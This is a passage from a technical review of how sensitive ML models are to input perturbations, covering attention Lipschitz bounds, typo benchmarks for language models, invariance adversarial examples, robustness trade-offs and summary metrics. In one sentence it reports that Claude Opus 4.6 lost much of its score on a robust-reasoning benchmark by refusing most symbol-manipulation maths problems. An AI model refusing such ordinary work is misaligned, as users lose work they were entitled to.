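Inside the model, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), so norms and gradients apply again. The difficulty is attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens. The softmax function turns dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger dot products giving larger weights.

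*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. A sequence of three one-number tokens, x, R and −R, shows why. Suppose attention uses these numbers directly. At x = 0, all the dot products for the first token are zero, so each token gets a weight of one third and the output is 0. A small positive x moves weight from −R to R, and the slope of the output at x = 0 is

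(1 + 2R²)/3.

The slope is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 changes the output from 0 to 5.8. Since R can be as large as we like, no single L works for all inputs.

If tokens can't exceed a fixed size R, L is finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves an upper bound of C√n on the local constant, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and R. For very large R, C no longer depends on R except in rare configurations, such as the point x = 0 above. With R = 100, the output reaches almost 100 by x = 0.1 and then levels off, so the response is extremely steep only in a tiny region near x = 0.

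On ordinary text, the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, grew only about as fast as n^(1/4), where n is the text length. Making a text 16 times as long would double the constant, whereas the bound allows it to quadruple. Specially constructed inputs did reach the √n growth that the bound allows. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives another local bound, which depends on how the attention weights are distributed. In the example, attention is very sensitive to perturbations when it spreads its weight over very different tokens, and hardly sensitive when one token has nearly all the weight.

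### Transformers with a limit on L

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models that keep a finite bound on L throughout training, as 1-Lipschitz image networks do. They divided the dot products by the vector length d instead of the usual √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as the token vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They also replaced the sums in the residual layers with weighted averages, removed the normalisation layers, and limited the norm of every weight matrix.

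The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly.

| Limit on the weight norms | Upper bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard design) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

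Getting a useful bound reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the standard model took four times as much training text and resulted in a bound too large to guarantee anything. That model's true L is probably far smaller than the bound, because the bound combines the worst cases of all the layers. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Limiting the weights therefore made the model more stable, but the bound doesn't measure by how much.

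The trade-off was milder for a model with 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. It had a bound below 2 and an accuracy of 60%, and its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a larger public baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not have been well tuned.

A Lipschitz bound of 10 is hard to translate into text edits when the size of an input change is measured by the largest change at any one token position. Two token vectors of size 1 can be up to 2 apart, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 20 whether one word changes or every word does. A typo can also change the number of tokens, and this measure can't compare sequences of different lengths.

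### Accuracy as the typo rate rises

Direct measurement is therefore the most practical way to get a degradation curve for text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos into 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the words in four benchmarks, changing one character or swapping two neighbouring ones in each chosen word. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions per benchmark. On GSM8K, the models' average accuracy was:

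| Words with a typo | Wrong neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 5% | 61.9% | 54.9% |
| 10% | 55.7% | 44.4% |
| 30% | 19.1% | 11.2% |

The shape of the curve depends on the type of typo. With swapped letters, accuracy fell most per typo at the lowest typo rates, while with wrong keys it fell faster above a typo rate of 10% than below it. Average accuracy across all four benchmarks dropped from 74% to below 40% at a typo rate of 30%. Guessing would give about 31%, because three of the benchmarks offer two or four options per question, so accuracy could not fall much further.

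Inserting fillers such as "um" or "you know", which lengthen the text without damaging any word, made almost no difference at any insertion rate. Zhu and colleagues found that how much typos broke words into unusual tokens predicted new errors better than the added length did. This suggests measuring perturbation size by counting damaged tokens instead of edits, though that measure is also incomplete. In one controlled test, wrong keys and swapped letters broke up the same share of tokens, but accuracy was 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters.

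Altered numbers caused most of the failures on GSM8K. A reader can usually guess a misspelt word from its context, but not a number. If swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, the original answer is no longer right, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the test rather than the models.

Stronger models also lost accuracy. These are averages over the four benchmarks, with typos in 10% of words:

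| Model | No typos | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy from wrong-key typos with reasoning on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3 points), although reasoning might be expected to help a model notice and repair typos.

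### The same rate can do different damage

The MulTypo program adds more realistic typos, based on keyboard layouts and on which hand types each letter, and leaves numbers unchanged. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 18 open models in 12 languages. People found its English typos natural in 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with 4.8 of 15 for typos that ignore the keyboard.

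For one model, Gemma-3-4B, Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with these cruder typos and with real edits from Wikipedia's history. The table shows scores on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K:

| Typo rate | MulTypo | Wikipedia edits | Typos that ignore the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| 40% | 42.7 | 36.2 | 26.0 |
| 70% | 38.8 | 16.4 | 12.0 |

At a rate of 70%, the score depended more on the kind of typo than on what the rate measures. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain part of their effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training text contains similar ones. The rate here also differs slightly from that of Zhu and colleagues, who counted affected words. MulTypo can put several typos into the same word, so a rate of 70% affects fewer than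 70% of the words.

The effect of a given typo rate also depends on the task and language. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma-3-4B scored 55.8 at a typo rate of 10% and still scored 43.2 at 70%. Averaged over tasks, a 10% typo rate lowered the Gemma models' scores by 11.9% in Russian but raised them by 2.0% in English. The rise is probably noise, but it shows that measured scores on text needn't fall steadily as the perturbation grows.

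Zhuo and colleagues inserted characters that are invisible on the screen, which they proposed as a way to stop people from pasting exam questions into a language model. The perturbation size is zero for a human reader, but inserting one invisible character after every visible one makes the edit distance equal to the length of the original text.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B on GSM8K | DeepSeek-Reasoner on GSM8K |
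|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Invisible characters reduced accuracy more when the input was longer. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to clean questions left Qwen3-30B's accuracy unchanged at about 96%. With one invisible character after each visible one, the same introduction lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. The rate of noise alone couldn't have predicted this drop, because it was the same with and without the introduction. The surrounding prompt also affects the result. An instruction to remove the noise first raised accuracy on noisy questions without the introduction from 57.5% to 72.8%.

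Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than misunderstanding. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to the text of maths problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the problems that involved manipulating symbols.

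## Is a model that changes less always better?

A function that returns the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and a flat degradation curve, but it is useless. The classifier from the first section that labels every image "7" has an unlimited certified radius, because a certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within that radius.

Too little change also causes errors in less extreme cases. Suppose the right answer is 10x for inputs x from 0 to 1. That answer rises by 10 over the range, but the output of a model with L = 1 can rise by at most 1, so the model must be wrong by at least 4.5 at one end or the other. Only a model with an L of at least 10 can be right over the whole range.

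### When the right answer changes but the model's doesn't

A classifier fails in the equivalent way when it keeps its old label after a perturbation has changed the correct one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such inputs invariance adversarial examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Changing "now" to "not" in the sentence about the shop creates one for any model that doesn't change its answer.

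Tramèr and colleagues tested image classifiers with small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. Their program took an MNIST test image, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used the differences to alter the test image within a fixed perturbation size. One author also altered images by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

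Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images and the hand edits on 26%. With ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. Under ℓ0, the program succeeded on 55%, and its successful changes altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. The table shows how often three classifiers gave the new label on only those images for which people's most common answer had changed.

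| Altered images | Ordinary network | Network trained on PGD attacks, ε = 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Each ℓ∞ row is based on only a few dozen images, but all five robust models in the study did worse than the ordinary network on all three sets. Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse, but it appeared even in networks trained with an ε below 0.1.

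Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier that was proved to be at least 87% accurate under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 images that the program made with perturbations of that size, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people had relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right, even for images that people now label differently.

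Such a model can still do well on the ordinary test set, because MNIST contains hardly any images halfway between two digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and this clue withstands perturbations of size 0.4. A model can score well by relying on it, even though having many bright pixels isn't what makes a digit an 8.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in another MNIST network. Training it on PGD attacks raised its accuracy under those attacks from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on 100 hand-made invariance examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 79.0% under PGD attacks and 71.0% on the invariance examples. This is a better compromise, though the network was still less accurate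 under PGD attacks than the one trained only on them, and less accurate on the invariance examples than the original network.

For colour photographs, a large ε can make the test unfair, because the network is marked wrong for changing its answer even when people change theirs too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ε of 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. For 727 of them, too few of the four recognised the original class, so the team classed these images as invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now clearly showed something else.

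If the three people had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% isn't a sensible target at this ε.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones.

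In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other inputs is ηy, where η is small, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single input is almost useless on its own. But the average of all 10,000 inputs has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

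An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 can shift each hint from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Many small changes add up, as they did for the linear score with 10,000 inputs. The attacker can't flip x₁, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its accuracy of 95%.

A classifier that is more than 95% accurate has to overrule x₁ in some of the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong and the hints point the other way. The attack makes the remaining 95% of cases look just like these, so the classifier overrules x₁ there too and gets them wrong. Those cases are 19 times as common, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from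 the problem itself.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image sets don't have this structure. The two classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, but Yang and colleagues found clear gaps between classes in four image sets. The distances below use the ℓ∞ norm and exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
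|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that withstands every perturbation smaller than r. The reasoning is similar to Huster and colleagues' argument about training examples. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the input's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An input from class A has a score of 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so a perturbation smaller than r changes each one by less than 1, and A still has the lowest score.

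This construction needs the distance to every possible member of a class. A training set contains only some of those images, so a network may still be unable to learn such a function from it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on PGD attacks correctly labelled 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, often helped. For one method on SVHN, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

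The same experiments show that reducing output changes too much can make a model less accurate. TRADES is a training method that penalises output changes under attack, with an adjustable penalty strength. Doubling the strength from 3 to 6 cut a small MNIST network's estimated local Lipschitz constant from 7.83 to 2.87. Accuracy fell from 98.96% to 97.54%, and even accuracy under attack fell from 96.66% to 93.68%. A larger network's outputs also changed less, but it lost no accuracy of either kind.

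### What robust models give up

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* provides this comparison for models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The last column below includes only models whose exact architecture has a published accuracy from ordinary training, about half of the 186 models.

| Data set and perturbation | Mean accuracy, unperturbed | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean difference from ordinary training |
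|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ labels 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unperturbed images correctly, so robustness now lowers accuracy on them by about six points. In 2020, Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 83.5% on unperturbed images and 43.5% under an attack weaker than AutoAttack. Both figures have risen so much since then that the 2020 networks can't have been close to an unavoidable limit.

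That supports Yang and colleagues' explanation for most of the early drop, but it doesn't show that the last six points can disappear. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still treats the trade-off as an open problem and compares its training method with many others designed to reduce it.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness can also require a much larger model. Their theorem concerns a model with p adjustable parameters and n training examples, each with d inputs. It makes three assumptions:

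- The parameters have limited size, and a small change to them changes the model's outputs only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. The probability that such a function differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian inputs satisfy this when their typical ℓ2 length is about 1.
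- The labels contain noise that the inputs can't predict.

If the model's mean squared error on the training labels is below the noise level by some fixed amount, the model has partly memorised the noise. In that case, with high probability, L is at least √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't often take both values, so it takes at least one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit n random labels, it must take that rare value about n/2 times, which has probability roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least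 about √(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. The images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so the table also gives the result for an effective dimension of 15.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) for d = 784 | √(nd/p) for d = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 600,000 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 million | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.14 |

A model needs roughly one parameter per training image to fit the labels, but about d parameters per image to fit them with a Lipschitz constant L near 1, where d is the effective dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke use effective dimensions of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which gives one to ten million parameters. In experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust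 networks of 2021 had. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

The formula shows how the limit scales, but the table's values are not proved limits for MNIST. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives a version with explicit constants. When c = 1, these constants reduce the limit for 60,000 images, 784 pixels and 60,000 parameters from 28 to less than 0.03. For a 95% guarantee, the training error must be at least 0.63 below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke assume only a few per cent of noise for MNIST, so the training error can't be that far below it and this version doesn't apply.

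The limit also depends on the assumptions. Peter shows that the same rate holds for inputs with somewhat heavier tails as long as the model isn't too large for its training set. When p is much larger than n, the proof guarantees only about n√d/p, and for some distributions the limit is that low. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry for bounded inputs and gets √(n/p), without the factor d. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the restriction on parameter size for two-layer networks with ReLU and similar units, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

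The law gives only a minimum for L, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model stays fragile at every size. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, as a small network gets wider, its average robustness first worsens, then improves and levels off. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. It concerns training error and the global ℓ2 constant, which one steep spot can determine, so it doesn't predict robust accuracy on new images.

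### How large should ε be?

A test that requires an unchanged answer is fair only up to the ε at which the right answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues define this limit separately for each input, as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true label. Above that size, a model that keeps its original answer can pass the test even when that answer is now wrong.

Distances between images in a data set give a rough upper limit on the perturbation size ε that an accurate model can resist. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Accuracy and robustness start to conflict at half this distance, as with certified radii, because a decision boundary has to pass between the two images. Risse and colleagues conclude that the conflict starts at about the full distance.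 For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, so the ε of 8/255 that is usual for CIFAR-10 would be almost too large. These distances also shrink as a data set grows. Risse and colleagues got 0.88 for MNIST from 10,000 images, and Yang and colleagues got 0.737 from the training set of 60,000.

People's judgements put the limit below half the distance that Yang and colleagues measured. For digits, half of 0.737 is 0.37, yet people relabelled 26% of the hand-edited digits at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is 0.106, or 27/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of the test images were already invalid at 8/255. Yang and colleagues' proof covers perturbations around images like those in the data set, and it assumes that the original label stays right throughout. Their measured distances can't confirm that assumption, because the data sets contain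 so few in-between images.

The experimenter should therefore perturb a sample of inputs at several sizes, ask people to label the results, and end the curve where their labels start to change. The experimenter can also keep ε fixed and remove the invalid images. When Bartoldson and colleagues did this, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. In regression, the correct output may change with every perturbation, so the experimenter should compare the change in the model's output with the change in the correct output. If the correct output is 10x, perturbing x by 0.1 should change the model's output by 1.

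Even a well-chosen ε leaves many harmless changes untested. Moving a digit one pixel sideways can change some pixels by almost 1, far more than the 0.3 that is sometimes enough to turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. If changes that preserve the label were always smaller than changes that alter it, one could classify any input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

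## Can a single number stand for the whole curve?

A single number can reliably rank models only when their curves don't cross. If one model has higher robust accuracy at every perturbation size, it also has the larger area under its curve, and most summaries will rank it first. When the curves cross, a summary has to give some perturbation sizes more weight than others, and the ranking can depend on those weights.

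This example compares two models on five test images. For model A, the smallest changes that produce a wrong label have sizes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, as in the section on attacks. For model B, the sizes are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

| ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The area under the curve is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher by this measure. But the area weights every size up to 1.5 equally. If the perturbations a model will meet are equally likely to have any size up to 0.25, the average worst-case accuracy is 76% for A and 100% for B.

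### Accuracy at one ε

Robust accuracy at one ε reflects only one point on the curve. Göpfert and colleagues proposed robustness curves so that the analysis would not depend on the choice of ε. One of the curves they plotted is for a problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, in which one input feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it.

A classifier that uses only the reliable input keeps its 95% accuracy for every ε below 1 under ℓ∞. With the numbers from the previous section (10,000 hints, each with a mean of 0.03), a classifier that averages the hints has a robust accuracy of Φ((0.03 − ε)/0.01). This is 99.9% at ε = 0 and falls to 95% at about 0.014, 50% at 0.03 and 0.1% at 0.06. The averaging classifier is therefore more accurate than the other in a test at ε = 0.01, but less accurate in a test at 0.02.

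The same thing happens with trained networks. Risse and colleagues attacked five published CIFAR-10 networks with PGD under ℓ∞. Their results, converted here from error to accuracy, were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| On PGD attacks | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| With a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins and PGD attacks | 58% | 37% | 16% |
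| Large margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The network trained on PGD attacks is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255. Papers at the time typically tested CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes up to 10/255, so all three values of ε are reasonable, but each gives a different ranking.

Testing at a few more perturbation sizes doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of sizes, one can find a data distribution and two classifiers where one classifier is more robust at every size in the first set and the other is more robust at every size in the second. The construction needs only inputs on a number line and two thresholds.

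When accuracy is reported at a fixed ε, a training method can also raise it by pushing decision boundaries just beyond that ε, without helping against slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues found a change of slope near the training ε in the curves of two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing images. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to that ε.

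### How far the rankings move

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places across these sizes. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences changed rank by at least two places.

The size of these moves partly reflects how close the models' accuracies are. At the usual ε of 4/255, AutoAttack left the two leading ImageNet models with 53.9% and 53.8% accuracy, a difference of one image in 1,000. The team also saw only one pair of ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual ε, so most of the ℓ∞ reordering presumably happens at smaller perturbations, where accuracy on unperturbed images matters more.

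Some crossings involve large differences, though. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, one model keeps 70.3% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and another keeps 58.9%. The second is more accurate at larger perturbations, by enough that the area under its whole curve is slightly larger.

Changing the norm can reorder the models even more. The table gives the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by area under the curve, which doesn't require choosing an ε.

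| Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each model ranks first under the norm it was trained for, and the ℓ∞ leader ranks in the bottom half under the other three norms. The rankings agree better on ImageNet, where all ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the same three are in the top four under every norm.

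Changing the norm can change which of two linear classifiers is more robust, because it rescales each classifier's curve by a factor that depends on its weights. Suppose classifier A has weights (1, 0), classifier B has weights (0.71, 0.71), and every input is 1.2 times as far from B's boundary as from A's under ℓ2. Switching to ℓ∞ leaves A's distances unchanged and divides B's by √2, so B's distances become 0.85 times A's. B is therefore more robust than A at every ε under ℓ2 but less robust at every ε under ℓ∞.

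### Average certified radius

Researchers who use randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, often report the average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. This average equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, for the same reason that the average distance equals the area under a robust-accuracy curve.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an average radius above any limit. Noise never changes its answer, so all N votes agree. With a permitted risk of error α, the lower confidence limit on the winning probability is then α^(1/N), and the radius is

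σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

This radius grows without limit as N increases. The classifier has this radius on every input from the class it always predicts, and a radius of zero on inputs from all other classes.

Their example compares this classifier with a much more useful one on a data set with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The more useful classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of each input correctly, so its majority vote is always right in the long run.

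| Noisy copies per input | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. With 100,000 copies, a common choice, its average is about 1.91, while the other classifier's average can't exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 no matter how many copies are drawn.

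The growth is "without limit" only in theory, because it is very slow. In this example, reaching an average of 3 would take about seven billion copies per input. But the bias towards the constant classifier, which comes from the shape of Φ⁻¹, is already present at ordinary sample sizes. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to a radius, roughly as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another input. Near a probability of 1, a small improvement adds more than 1,000 times as much as the same improvement near one half, and an improvement that stays below one half adds nothing.

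Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the average certified radius by neglecting difficult images. Partway through training, they discarded images that the network often misclassified under noise. They sampled the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that would still make the network misclassify those. Their method had the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 among the methods they compared. The table compares it with plain training on noisy images, showing certified accuracy in per cent at five radii.

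| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, σ = 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Easy images, σ = 0.5 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Plain, best σ at each radius | – | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
| Easy images, best σ at each radius | – | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

At σ = 0.5, the average rose by 35% while certified accuracy at radius zero fell by 9.4 points. Published methods with high averages show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised their model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average alone, without improving accuracy at every radius.

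They suggest two replacements. One applies if everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same α: authors can then report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, as in the last two rows of the table. By that measure, plain training leads only at radii below 0.25, so much of its apparent advantage at small radii came from fixing σ at 0.5. But these rows don't describe any one classifier, and someone who deploys a model has to choose a single σ and accept its whole curve.

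When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of the probabilities, estimated from about 100,000 copies per input. In their two-class example, the useful classifier has a probability of 0.9 on every input, while the constant one has 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The distribution shows that the constant classifier fails on half the inputs. If one model has a larger share of inputs above each probability threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is better for any number of copies. Otherwise the distributions cross, and the reader has to decide which part matters.

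Researchers still use mean and median radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats both average radius and certified accuracy as important, and analyses how much certified accuracy drops when the experimenter draws fewer copies. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), more smoothing noise increased the mean certified radius of a model that estimates people's ages but made its estimates less accurate, so anyone comparing versions by mean radius alone would have chosen the noisiest one.

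A median can be just as misleading if most radii reach the ceiling set by the number of copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports median radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for one detector at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These are the radii that 200 unanimous votes give when α is 0.001. The median quadrupled because σ did, and it does not show how much larger the radii would be with more copies.

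*RRISE* (2026) reports certified accuracy at radius zero, the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and certified at some positive radius. The constant classifier would score only 50% on this measure, however many copies it used.

### An index fitted to the curve

Levene and Harris summarise their noise curves with a robustness index meant to compare models regardless of scale. They start from the fitted Gompertz function and remove its floor d and ceiling a, which leaves

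g(σ) = exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here g is the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the error has covered at noise strength σ. Each model is compared with every other model by the fraction of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 over which its g is at or below the other model's. The model's index is the average of these fractions, so 1 is the best possible score.

The cancer-deaths network scores 0.99 and the heart-disease network 0.28. The errors suggest the opposite order:

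| | Cancer deaths | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Noise at which the error doubles | 0.055 | not by σ = 1 |
| Share of the range covered at σ = 0.5 | 11% | 37% |
| Error at σ = 0.5, relative to no noise | 26 times | 1.5 times |
| Share of the range covered at σ = 1 | 39% | 78% |
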